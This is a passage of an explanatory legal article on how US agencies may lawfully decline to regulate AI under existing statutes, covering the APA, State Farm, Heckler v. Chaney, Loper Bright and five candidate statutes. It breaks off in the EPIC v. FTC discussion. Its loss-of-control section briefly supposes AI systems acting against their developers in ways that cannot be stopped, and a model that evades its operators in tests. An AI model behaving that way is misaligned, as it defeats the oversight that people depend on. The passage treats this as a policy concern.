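# When US Agencies Decline to Regulate AI Under Existing Statutes: Lawful Deferral and the Duty to Explain

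## What agency inaction is, and how it arises with AI

In US administrative law, agency inaction is a federal agency's failure or refusal to use a power that Congress has given it. The agency may have denied or ignored a request, delayed a decision, or dropped a plan. Most inaction is unremarkable, because every agency has more powers than its staff can use. It becomes a legal dispute when someone the power could have protected argues in court that the agency had to act or give better reasons for not acting.

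Advanced AI leaves a lot of room for disputes over agency inaction. Congress has passed few laws about it, and many agencies hold older, broader powers that could reach some of its risks, but most have not used those powers to write rules. These disputes raise the questions of whether an agency that could regulate now may lawfully wait, and what it must say about its reasons if it does. The questions are separate because an agency can be free to wait and still lose in court over a bad explanation, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did in Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), a case about greenhouse gases.

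### Delegated power, rules and enforcement

A federal agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. Some statutes order an agency to write a rule on a particular subject by a set date. Others grant a broad power, which lawyers call general statutory authority, and leave its use largely to the agency. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, has had authority since 1938 over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. That phrase names no technology, so it can cover products that did not exist in 1938.

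The AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026, a pending bill listed in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), would direct the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign-finance law, to write a regulation on disclosing AI-generated content in campaign communications. If Congress passed the bill, the FEC would violate it by not writing the regulation. Under the general statute it has today, the FEC has some discretion over whether to write one, but it is hard to determine how much.

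Agencies use their powers mainly by making rules and by enforcing the law against particular parties. Legally, a rule is an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. The kind that matters here binds everyone in the class it covers, much as a statute does. Enforcement applies existing law to a particular party, usually over something that party has done, and ends in an order, a settlement or a court judgment. In 2024 the FTC used both methods against fake consumer reviews. It issued a rule, applying to businesses generally, against such reviews, including those written by AI. It also brought a case against one company, Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce them. A rule covers even firms that nobody has complained about, and they can learn from it in advance what the agency expects. Enforcement is usually quicker to start, but other firms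 have to guess what it means for them.

Writing a rule takes time. An agency generally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then publishes the final rule, according to *Petitions for Rulemaking* by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as reproduced by the National Archives, requires the agency to include a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, and normally to publish the rule at least 30 days before it takes effect.

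### What the Administrative Procedure Act provides

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), enacted in 1946, governs how agencies make rules and how courts review what agencies do or fail to do. Seven of its provisions are relevant to agency inaction.

Three provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act apply when someone asks an agency to act. Section 553(e) gives any "interested person" the right to petition an agency to issue, amend, or repeal a rule. The Congressional Research Service calls this route "arguably underused." Section 555(b) requires an agency to conclude a matter presented to it "within a reasonable time," but sets no specific deadline. Section 555(e) requires an agency to give prompt notice when it denies a written petition. The notice must briefly state the grounds unless the agency is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory.

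A petitioner has a right to ask for a rule and get an answer, but no general right to the rule itself. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, describes the agency's duties as "limited requirements to consider and respond." ACUS's *Petitions for Rulemaking* (2014) divides those requirements into timeliness and a rational explanation. Filing a petition is easy and requires no special form, but according to ACUS, the requirements for suing afterwards are stricter.

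The other four provisions concern courts. Courts review "agency action," which section 551(13) of the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* defines to include a rule or an order, the denial of one, and a "failure to act." Without those last words, a person ignored by an agency would have nothing to challenge.

However, under section 701(a)(2) of the U.S. Code's *Application; definitions* (2011), the chapter on judicial review does not apply where the law commits an action to agency discretion. Courts use this exception where a statute gives them no standard for judging the agency's choice, and much of the law on inaction depends on which choices fall within it.

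Where review is available, section 706, the U.S. Code's *Scope of review*, gives the court its powers. Under 706(1), the court must compel action that the agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed." A petitioner who has heard nothing for years will usually rely on this provision to seek an order that the agency decide. Under 706(2)(A), the court must set aside action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion," or otherwise contrary to law. A petitioner who has received a refusal will rely on this provision to ask the court to set the refusal aside, after which the agency normally has to reconsider.

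### State Farm and the arbitrary-and-capricious test

In practice, courts deciding whether an agency's decision is "arbitrary" or "capricious" require much more than that it not be random. The standard account of what they require comes from Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm, a 1983 Supreme Court decision.

The case was about a car safety rule. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required carmakers to fit restraints that work without any action by the occupant, either airbags or automatic seatbelts, starting with 1982 models. In 1981, under a new administration, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration rescinded the requirement. The agency reasoned that manufacturers now planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, that most of these belts would be easy to detach, and that people would detach them. It concluded that the safety benefit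 had become too uncertain to justify the cost. Insurance companies sued to challenge the rescission.

The challengers won. All nine justices agreed that the agency had given no reason for rejecting an obvious alternative, which was to require airbags if belts were the problem. Five justices also thought the agency had dismissed detachable automatic belts too quickly, because it had not considered that these belts protect people unless they unfasten them, whereas ordinary belts must be buckled each time.

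From the opinion comes a list of ways in which a decision can fail. It is arbitrary if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely overlooked an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that runs against the evidence it had;
- reached a result so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

The court checks whether the agency looked at the relevant data and connected the facts to the result, not whether the court would have made the same choice. It also judges the agency on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so a better argument that government lawyers think of later does not help. *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo on AI and rulemaking by Elizabeth Skerry of the advocacy group Public Citizen, quotes a common short form of the test, that an action must be "reasonable and reasonably explained."

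State Farm is especially relevant to waiting because the agency's main reason was uncertainty. The Court accepted that regulators often have to decide without knowing everything, but it did not accept "substantial uncertainty" as a sufficient justification by itself. The agency had to explain what the evidence showed and why the remaining doubt justified dropping the rule rather than keeping it or investigating further. An agency that declines to regulate AI because the technology is changing quickly is making a similar argument and can expect courts to require a similar explanation.

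State Farm is only a partial guide to AI, however, because it concerned the rescission of a rule, and most agencies have no AI rule to rescind. The carmakers had argued that rescinding a rule deserves no closer review than declining to write one. The Court disagreed, because a rescission reverses the agency's own earlier judgment and so differs substantially from a failure to act. Courts can borrow the case's terms to judge an agency's refusal to regulate AI, but the case does not settle how closely they should review that refusal. In a partial dissent, Justice Rehnquist and three other justices added that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for reappraising a program's costs and benefits. On that view, a new administration's dislike of regulation can prompt a reappraisal, provided the agency stays within the statute and still assesses the record.

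### Five forms of inaction

"The agency did nothing" can describe quite different events, and the differences decide what a court can do about them.

- Silence on a petition. Someone asks for a rule and the agency neither grants nor refuses the request. In November 2025 an individual, Andrew Gonzalez, petitioned the FTC for a rule on disclosing AI systems that companies use for profiling and pricing: Gonzalez (2025), in *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Deceptive Pricing Architecture and Algorithmic Market Manipulation*, invoked section 553(e). The Federal Trade Commission (2026) published a notice of receipt in January and took comments until February 23. It added that publication does not affect the petition's legal status or final disposition. Until the FTC grants or refuses the petition, Gonzalez has silence, though a few months of it would not by themselves be unlawful.
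- Denial. The agency refuses the petition in a final decision, as the FEC did in 2024 with a request for a rule on AI deepfakes in campaign advertising. A denial produces a document with reasons in it, which gives a court something to read.
- Announced deferral. The agency lets it be known that it will not decide yet. In January 2026 the head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, Chris Mufarrige, told a conference that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026). This is good evidence of the agency's mood. It is weak material for a lawsuit, since a bureau director's remark is not a decision by the Commission.
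- Withdrawal of a proposed rule. The agency publishes a proposal, collects comments and then abandons it. In June 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have made brokers and investment advisers eliminate or neutralize certain conflicts of interest in their use of predictive data analytics, AI included. A withdrawal leaves behind the agency's own earlier case for acting, which a challenger can hold up against the reasons for stopping.
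- Non-enforcement. The agency decides not to investigate or prosecute a particular violation. A close AI example is Rytr again: in December 2025, Bloomberg Law reports, the FTC reopened and set aside its 2024 consent order against the company. Strictly speaking, that undid a finished case, whereas the pure form is a case that the agency never brings. Courts usually treat the pure form as a matter of agency discretion, which makes it the hardest of the five to challenge.

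### The position at the end of 2026

Congress has not passed a general statute on advanced AI. In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no federal law establishing broad authority to regulate the development or use of AI. Eighteen months later, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described states as legislating without a comprehensive federal law. Steptoe's selective tracker listed one enacted law in August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice.

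Of the many AI bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, comes closest to a general regime for the most powerful systems. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those developers would have to report incidents and undergo independent audits, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill's Democratic co-author was still rewriting it in November, and her Republican partner had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the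 midterm elections and will take control in January 2027, with a Republican president in office. Crowell & Moring expects more bills but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

Meanwhile, the requests go to agencies under existing laws. Some agencies have acted. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centers abroad, Lau and colleagues report. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also acted, mostly by means other than rules on AI. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in April that the agency would use its existing authority against deceptive AI claims and AI-facilitated fraud, but he also said it should not be a general regulator of AI, according to Koenig (2026) in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*. Under a presidential order, the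 FTC drafted a policy statement about state AI laws and took comments on it until July 31. By October it was planning to seek testimony from executives at leading AI developers about dangers to consumers, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

An agency can act on a practice without answering a petition for a rule on it. Personalized pricing, the subject of Gonzalez's petition, is an example. Ferguson said in September that the FTC was preparing to demand data from companies for a study of the practice and had already begun enforcement actions over failures to disclose it, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. Neither step answers a petition for a rule, because a study does not bind any company and an enforcement action binds only the company it names.

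## Finding a statute that reaches the AI risk

An agency does not break the law by failing to use a power it lacks, so anyone who wants a rule on AI first has to find a statute that would support one. The wording of that statute also determines how freely the agency may wait and which reasons for waiting a court will accept.

A statute rarely has to mention AI to apply to it. In 2023 the FTC, the Justice Department and two other agencies jointly announced that "existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems." Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues quote the announcement in *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 survey by two progressive policy groups, the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact. The difficulty is usually in showing that a particular statute's wording covers a particular risk.

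### Coverage, trigger and verb

The three things to look for in a grant of power are whom and what it covers, what must be true before the agency can act, and whether the agency "shall" or "may" act once that condition is met.

A statute's coverage is the easiest of its limits to overlook. The FTC's power over unfair or deceptive practices leaves out banks, federal credit unions, common carriers and airlines, so an FTC rule on AI pricing could not bind an airline. Other statutes cover only certain things, such as vehicles or exports.

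A statute's trigger is the condition for an agency to act, such as a finding that a product is dangerous or that a bad practice is common. A trigger based on future harm suits AI better than one that requires a record of past harm, because many of the worst risks have no such record.

The statute's verb determines how much freedom the agency has once the condition is met. Under "shall," the agency decides only whether the condition exists, while under "may," it also decides whether acting on it is a sensible use of its time.

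Congress often combines the two approaches in the form "shall, when in its judgment." The best-known example is the Clean Air Act provision at issue in Massachusetts v. EPA, which says the head of the EPA "shall by regulation prescribe" standards for pollutants from new cars that "in his judgment" contribute to air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. The Supreme Court read "in his judgment" to apply to the question of danger, so if the agency finds danger, it has to regulate. An agency that wants to wait under this kind of statute needs a reason that bears on the danger, for example that the evidence is too thin to support a finding either way. It cannot accept that the pollutant is dangerous and decline to regulate because other work matters more. An agency with a "may" statute can give a reason close to that, provided it explains itself.

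An agency has fewer acceptable reasons for waiting when it must judge a fact than when it must judge whether action would serve the public interest. A public-interest judgment leaves it nearly as many reasons as a statute that says "may." Some statutes also use "shall" to grant a power without imposing a duty.

### Five candidate statutes

#### The Federal Trade Commission Act

Under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the FTC is "empowered and directed" to prevent unfair or deceptive practices (U.S. Code, *Federal Trade Commission*, 2022). A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, "substantial injury to consumers" that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before anyone is hurt.

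When the FTC has reason to believe that a company is breaking this law, it "shall issue" a complaint, but only if it also believes a proceeding would be in the public interest. That condition lets the agency consider staffing, priorities and the strength of the case, so this "shall" helps a petitioner much less than the one in the Clean Air Act.

Rulemaking under section 18 is discretionary. The Commission "may prescribe" rules, according to the U.S. Code's *Unfair or deceptive acts or practices rulemaking proceedings*. A rule gives the FTC more leverage than section 5 alone, because a company that knowingly breaks one faces a civil penalty for each violation. But the Commission can propose a rule only if it has reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent." Under the U.S. Code, it must either have already issued cease-and-desist orders about the practice or have other information that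 indicates "a widespread pattern" of it.

The prevalence requirement is an obstacle to regulating advanced AI, but only the practice has to be widespread, not the injury. If most leading developers released models without a certain safety test, and the omission was likely to injure consumers substantially, the FTC could in principle find a widespread pattern before any injury occurred. Building that record would be hard because there are only a handful of developers, and each tests differently and publishes only part of what it does.

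#### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the President direct industry toward defense needs, and it has repeatedly widened the Act's definition of "national defense" since then. Under Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the President "shall be entitled" to obtain from "any person" the reports and records that may be necessary or appropriate, "in his discretion," to administer the Act. Despite the word "shall," the section allows the President to collect this information but does not require him to.

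The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act on AI. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report on training, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The episode suggests that a power of this kind guarantees little, since a new president could stop using it without any change in the law.

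Most of the Act's powers were due to lapse on September 30, 2026, and a House bill would have extended them for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. By its own terms, section 705 continues for two years after the rest of the Act ends. But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list it among the provisions exempt from the expiry date, so its status after a lapse would be open to dispute. Anyone relying on section 705 needs to check the Act's current expiry date first.

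#### The Export Control Reform Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has the strongest wording of the five. The President "shall control" exports of items under US jurisdiction. If an interagency review identifies an emerging technology as essential to national security, the Secretary of Commerce "shall establish appropriate controls" on its export.

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, describes how broadly the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has used its export powers. The bureau's control list has more than 3,000 entries, and an "export" can include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. The bureau can also act quickly. After it restricted advanced chips in October 2022, Nvidia redesigned two of them to fall just outside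 the limits. A year later the bureau closed that gap with a rule that took effect within days. In January 2025 it issued a rule adding the weights of some closed models to the list, but in May, under the new administration, it announced that it would rescind the rule.

But the Act has a serious drawback for petitioners, because a later provision exempts functions under it, with narrow exceptions, from the APA's chapters on rulemaking and judicial review. An outsider therefore has the least chance of getting a court to enforce the statute with the firmest duty to act.

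#### The Consumer Product Safety Act

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 covers "any article, or component part thereof" that people buy or use at home, at school or in recreation. It excludes some products that other agencies regulate, such as cars and drugs. The Consumer Product Safety Commission "may promulgate" safety standards, and each requirement must be "reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury."

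A home robot whose software makes it strike people would fit these words easily, but a chatbot that people reach through a browser may not be an "article" at all. The Act counts only death, bodily injury and serious or frequent illness as injuries, which leaves out fraud and manipulation. Under the Act, the Commission also "shall rely upon" a voluntary industry standard instead of its own rule if the standard would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to follow it. An AI company that adopts a credible industry standard therefore gives the Commission a statutory reason not to regulate.

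#### The Motor Vehicle Safety Act

State Farm arose under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The Secretary of Transportation, acting through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), "shall prescribe motor vehicle safety standards." Each standard must be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and "be stated in objective terms."

This "shall" requires NHTSA to have safety standards, but the sentence does not mention automated driving or any other technology, so a petitioner could not show from it alone that NHTSA must write a standard for AI drivers. Such a standard would also be hard to state in objective terms, because NHTSA would need a test that gives the same result each time for software that may respond differently to nearly identical scenes. The existing standards, by contrast, are too specific, since those for vehicle controls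 assume a human operator, as the International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a research group that favors light regulation, points out.

NHTSA can also act on defects without issuing a new standard. In December 2023, after an agency investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive.

| Statute | Trigger | Verb | AI risk it reaches | Main gap |
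|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 (cases) | Reason to believe a practice is unfair or deceptive, and a public interest in proceeding | "shall issue" a complaint | False claims about AI; careless releases likely to injure consumers | The FTC judges the public interest, so it chooses its cases |
| FTC Act, section 18 (rules) | An unfair or deceptive practice that is "prevalent" | "may prescribe" | The same practices across an industry | Needs earlier orders or a widespread pattern |
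| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Information needed to administer the Act | "shall be entitled," "in his discretion" | Hidden training runs and test results | Yields information only; has an expiry date |
| Export Control Reform Act | An export, or a technology identified as essential to national security | "shall control"; "shall establish" | Chips or model weights reaching foreign rivals | Misses purely domestic conduct; almost no APA review |
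| Consumer Product Safety Act | An unreasonable risk of injury from a consumer product | "may promulgate" | Toys, robots and appliances that run on AI | Online software may not be an "article"; voluntary standards come first |
| Motor Vehicle Safety Act | The need for motor vehicle safety | "shall prescribe" | Automated driving | Vehicles only; no duty to write a particular standard |

### Loss of control as a test case

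These statutes work best on risks that come with a product or a transaction. They are harder to apply to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer and users in ways they cannot correct or stop. The worry is usually about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and the harm could start inside the developer's own data center before the company has sold anything.

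The FTC Act comes closest to a general safety duty. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the FTC could treat releasing a model without accepted safety practices as unfair, much as it has treated careless data security. The data-security cases mostly ended in settlements that required better practices and outside audits, and in a few related cases companies had to delete models built with illegally collected data. But the theory depends on commercial release and on injury to consumers. A model used only inside a company has no obvious consumers. The FTC would also have to show that injury was likely, and researchers disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Bullock and colleagues also report that commentators think section 5 would be an "awkward tool" for national security risks. The FTC's power to conduct industry studies fits better, because it lets the agency demand confidential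 information without alleging wrongdoing.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act would reach the same developers earlier, during training. The government could learn that a model had evaded its operators in tests, but section 705 would not let it order the company to stop. Another part of the Act lets the President allocate materials and facilities for national defense. Bullock and colleagues write that the government could, in theory, use that power to direct scarce chips to developers that meet safety conditions. They consider this unlikely because no administration has used the power since the Cold War, and this use would be more aggressive than any before it.

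Export controls would apply if a dangerous model's weights left the country, but not if the model caused harm while running on a server in Virginia. The regulations also generally exempt software that its developer has published without restriction, so they mostly don't cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. Removing that exemption would raise a First Amendment problem, because courts in the 1990s struck down export rules on publishing encryption software as restraints on speech. Bullock and colleagues think the government's case might be stronger for weights, because they instruct a computer but no human can read them.

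The two product-safety laws cover the risk only when it appears in a particular product. NHTSA could act on a car that does not respond when its driver tries to take over, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission could act on a household robot that will not switch off. Neither agency could address the model behind the car or robot as a danger in itself.

None of the five statutes supports a comprehensive rule against loss of control, but between them they support narrower measures, such as mandatory reporting, conditions on exporting weights, and cases against companies that misdescribe their safety testing. An agency petitioned for the comprehensive rule can fairly argue that it lacks the power to issue one. That argument is much weaker if the petition asks for one of the narrower measures.

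### Three surveys of existing authority

Researchers published three surveys of existing authority in the summer of 2024. The surveys reach different conclusions largely because they begin in different places.

Bullock and colleagues would like the government to track and license AI hardware and the creation and release of frontier models, and they ask whether existing laws would allow it. Their short answer is "no," but they rank the laws that could do part of the job, deliberately including some weak candidates. The high-ranked options include the first three statutes above, conditions on federal funding, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President regulate transactions with foreigners in a declared emergency. They argue that funding conditions would probably survive a challenge when attached to contracts, but that a developer could escape them by doing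 without federal money.

Bullock and colleagues have doubts about the use of the Defense Production Act, the one power that the government actually used on frontier developers. The Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 of the Act for one-time surveys of an industry, whereas the 2023 order demanded reports on an "ongoing basis." In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had objected even to the surveys as a peacetime intrusion on business. Critics of the 2023 order argued that the Act is about production and not restriction. Bullock and colleagues find that argument legally dubious, but they regard the order as unusual by historical standards. Nobody had sued when they wrote, so no court had settled the matter.

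Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues begin with agencies, covering the White House, the Departments of Labor and Education, and the housing and financial regulators. Most of their more than 80 recommendations concern the use of AI in decisions that these bodies already oversee, such as lending and tenant screening. The survey is useful for finding actions to request, but it offers little assurance that they would hold up in court, because the researchers did not analyze the litigation risk of each recommendation. They also report that a 2019 executive order and later White House guidance told agencies to list their powers over AI, and that apparently only the Department of Health and Human Services answered in detail. This helps explain why the maps of those powers came from outside government.

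In *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) start with one sector, commercial aviation, and trace its AI uses to the offices and statutes that govern them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft before it can legally fly, and that power covers every technology on board. Corrigan and colleagues conclude that the agency appears to need no new powers over onboard AI, but that its current rules are not ready for it. Its software checks are designed for "repeatable and deterministic results," which many AI systems cannot provide.

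For a petitioner, CSET's finding is the most useful of the three because it distinguishes a missing power from an outdated rule. If the FAA refused to update its software checks, it could hardly argue that aircraft software is outside its authority, so it would have to defend the delay on the merits. The International Center for Law & Economics uses the same kind of mismatch to argue for fewer obstacles to AI, so showing that a rule is outdated does not settle whether the new one should be stricter.

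The surveys make their most confident claims about AI in businesses that an agency already supervises, and their least confident about general-purpose models as such. Even Corrigan and colleagues, who favor relying on existing agencies, accept that some generative chatbots may not fall neatly under any agency's jurisdiction. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues expect serious oversight to require new legislation, as do Bullock and colleagues. The Supreme Court changed how courts read agency powers that same summer, so none of the three surveys is a current legal opinion.

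### When the agency claims it lacks the power

Under Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1984), courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron on June 28, 2024, in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo. It held that the APA requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider the agency's view but may not defer to it merely because the statute is ambiguous.

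This makes a new AI rule riskier. If the FTC read "unfair" to cover careless training of a frontier model, it would have to persuade the court that this was the best reading of words that Congress wrote in 1938 and qualified with the consumer-injury test in 1994. Showing that the reading was permissible would no longer be enough.

The loss of deference also affects agencies that refuse to act. Under Chevron, an agency that preferred a narrow reading of its own powers could expect a court to accept that reading. Now the court decides independently whether the agency lacks authority. If it finds that the agency has authority, the refusal normally fails, even if the agency had good practical reasons that it did not give at the time.

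Loper Bright leaves agencies more freedom when they decline as a matter of policy. The Court accepted that Congress can delegate discretion, with a word such as "appropriate," and that judges must respect the delegation within its limits. If a statute says an agency "may" act, a court's finding that the agency has the power does not by itself create a duty to use it. An agency lawyer drafting a refusal therefore does better to state and support "we cannot" and "we choose not to" separately, because the policy ground may still save the decision if the legal ground fails.

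The major questions doctrine also makes ambitious rules harder to justify. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court considered the EPA's plan to cut power-plant emissions by shifting electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Court held that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for a power of such economic and political significance. The Court was suspicious because the EPA had found the power in a little-used provision and Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program. In Biden v. Nebraska (2023), the Court applied the doctrine to a spending program that would have canceled about $430 billion in student debt.

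A federal license for frontier models under the FTC Act would have most of the same features. The FTC would be claiming a large new power under old, general language while Congress was still considering bills such as the FRONTIER Act. A rule requiring accurate statements about safety tests would be much closer to the FTC's ordinary work.

The major questions doctrine's reach over presidential powers is less settled. In Learning Resources v. Trump, decided in February 2026, the Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. Six justices agreed on that result, but only three relied on the doctrine. The other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The case did not concern AI, but it suggests that basing an AI licensing scheme on the word "regulate" in the same statute would be risky.

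An agency can also cite the major questions doctrine to justify refusing to act. The EPA made an early version of that argument in Massachusetts v. EPA and lost, and its 2026 rescission of the endangerment finding for greenhouse gases again relies on a claim that it lacks authority. Whether the doctrine applies is a question of law, so the agency gets no deference on it. Whether it applies also depends on what the petitioner asked for. If the petition seeks a disclosure rule, an agency that denies it because the agency lacks authority to license the whole AI industry has not addressed the request.

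An agency's past statements can also weaken its claim that it lacks authority. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when the agencies issued their 2023 statement, said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Her words do not bind a later Commission, which may read the law differently. But a challenger can cite them if the Commission later denies having authority, so it would do well to explain why its reading changed.

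## Choosing a request whose refusal a court will review

Someone who has found a statute that covers an AI risk still has to decide what to ask the agency to do. They can file a complaint about one company, demand better supervision of the industry, or petition for a rule. Courts almost never review an agency's refusal to pursue a particular company, but they do review its refusal to write a rule, even if the agency gives the same reason for both.

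The table lists the main options. It includes proposals that an agency has dropped or stopped working on, because a challenger may want to sue over those without filing a request first.

| Request or challenge | AI example | Can a court review the refusal? | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint asking the agency to investigate or sue | A developer misdescribes its safety tests | Almost never | When quick action matters more than a right to sue |
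| Demand that the agency run a program better | Closer supervision of frontier developers | Only if a statute requires a specific step | Rarely; a petition for a specific rule is usually better |
| Petition for a rule under the APA | A rule requiring accurate statements about safety tests | Yes, with a lot of deference | In most cases |
| Challenge to the withdrawal of a proposed rule | The SEC's predictive-analytics proposal | Probably | When the agency had built a substantial record |
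| Challenge to a stalled proposal | The Commerce Department's reporting proposal | Usually not, because there is no decision | Rarely; a new petition may force a decision |
| Petition under the toxic-substances law | A dangerous chemical, even one designed with AI | Yes, in a fresh trial | Only for chemicals |
| Vehicle-safety petition for a standard | A standard for automated driving | Yes, with a lot of deference | When the risk comes from a vehicle |
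| Vehicle-safety petition for a defect investigation | A faulty driver-assistance system | Probably not | When published reasons would be useful in themselves |

### Complaints that ask for enforcement

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) is the leading case on refusals to enforce. Prisoners facing lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for warning labels on the drugs, seizures from prisons and prosecutions of suppliers. The FDA had approved the drugs only for medical uses, and the prisoners argued that untrained staff might give them in ways that caused a slow and painful death. The FDA commissioner refused. He thought the agency's jurisdiction was unclear, and added that he would decline to use it anyway because the FDA generally pursued unapproved uses only when it saw a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud.

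The Supreme Court held that courts could not review this refusal because section 701(a)(2) excludes action committed to agency discretion. Courts normally presume that they can review agency action. The Court reversed that presumption for refusals to enforce, so the challenger has to show that Congress meant to limit the agency's discretion.

Justice Rehnquist's opinion gives several reasons for the different treatment. Before bringing a case, an agency must consider whether it would win, whether the case fits its policies and whether its staff would be better used elsewhere, and it knows more about these questions than a judge does. Declining to act usually coerces no one and gives a court less to examine than an order would. It also resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which has long belonged to the executive branch.

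The Court also left it to Congress to decide whether the interests at stake were important enough to justify judicial review. A petitioner is therefore unlikely to avoid Heckler by arguing that an AI system could cause a catastrophe, however good the evidence is.

The presumption has limits, although the Court settled only the first of these:

- Congress may have given the agency guidelines for enforcement. In Dunlop v. Bachowski (1975), the statute required the Secretary of Labor to investigate a union member's complaint about an election, and to sue on finding probable cause of a violation. That gave the courts a standard to apply.
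- The agency may have refused "based solely on the belief that it lacks jurisdiction." The Court left this situation open.
- The agency may have adopted a general policy so extreme that it abdicates its statutory responsibilities. The Court left this open too, citing a 1973 case about a federal department that had failed to enforce civil rights law against segregated schools it funded.
- The agency may be refusing to enforce a valid regulation that is still in effect, or violating someone's constitutional rights. Justice Brennan listed both in a concurrence as questions that the Court had not decided.

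The word "solely" makes the jurisdiction exception easy for an agency to avoid. The FDA commissioner had given a discretionary reason as well as a jurisdictional one, and the Court did not rule on the jurisdictional one. An agency lawyer who adds a sentence about priorities can probably prevent a court from reviewing a refusal to enforce.

An abdication claim needs much more than one refusal. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that an agency may not keep postponing a decision if doing so nullifies the statute. But they accept that courts might find this principle difficult to enforce, according to The Regulatory Review's *How Should We Judge Agencies’ Decisions “Not to Decide?”* The claim would be weak against the FTC because it has brought AI cases.

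The AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights, is a close example of Brennan's question about regulations still in effect. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, and its head told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. In February 2026 the bureau sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule, then withdrew it from review in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The bureau had therefore stopped enforcing the rule well before it finished rescinding it. A court would probably never reach Brennan's question, though, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the bureau's work from APA review.

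Justice Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but would have reviewed the FDA's refusal and deferred to its reasons. He thought an agency should normally win if it can show that it had more pressing problems, as the FDA could. His approach would let a court catch an agency that had ignored the evidence, which the majority's approach normally would not, because courts would not review the agency's reasons.

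#### EPIC v. FTC and the OpenAI complaint

In 2012, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, tried to overcome the Heckler presumption. The year before, Google had settled FTC charges over its social network, Buzz, by accepting an order that barred it from misrepresenting how it protected users' privacy. EPIC believed Google's plan to combine user data across its services would violate that order, and sued to make the FTC enforce it.

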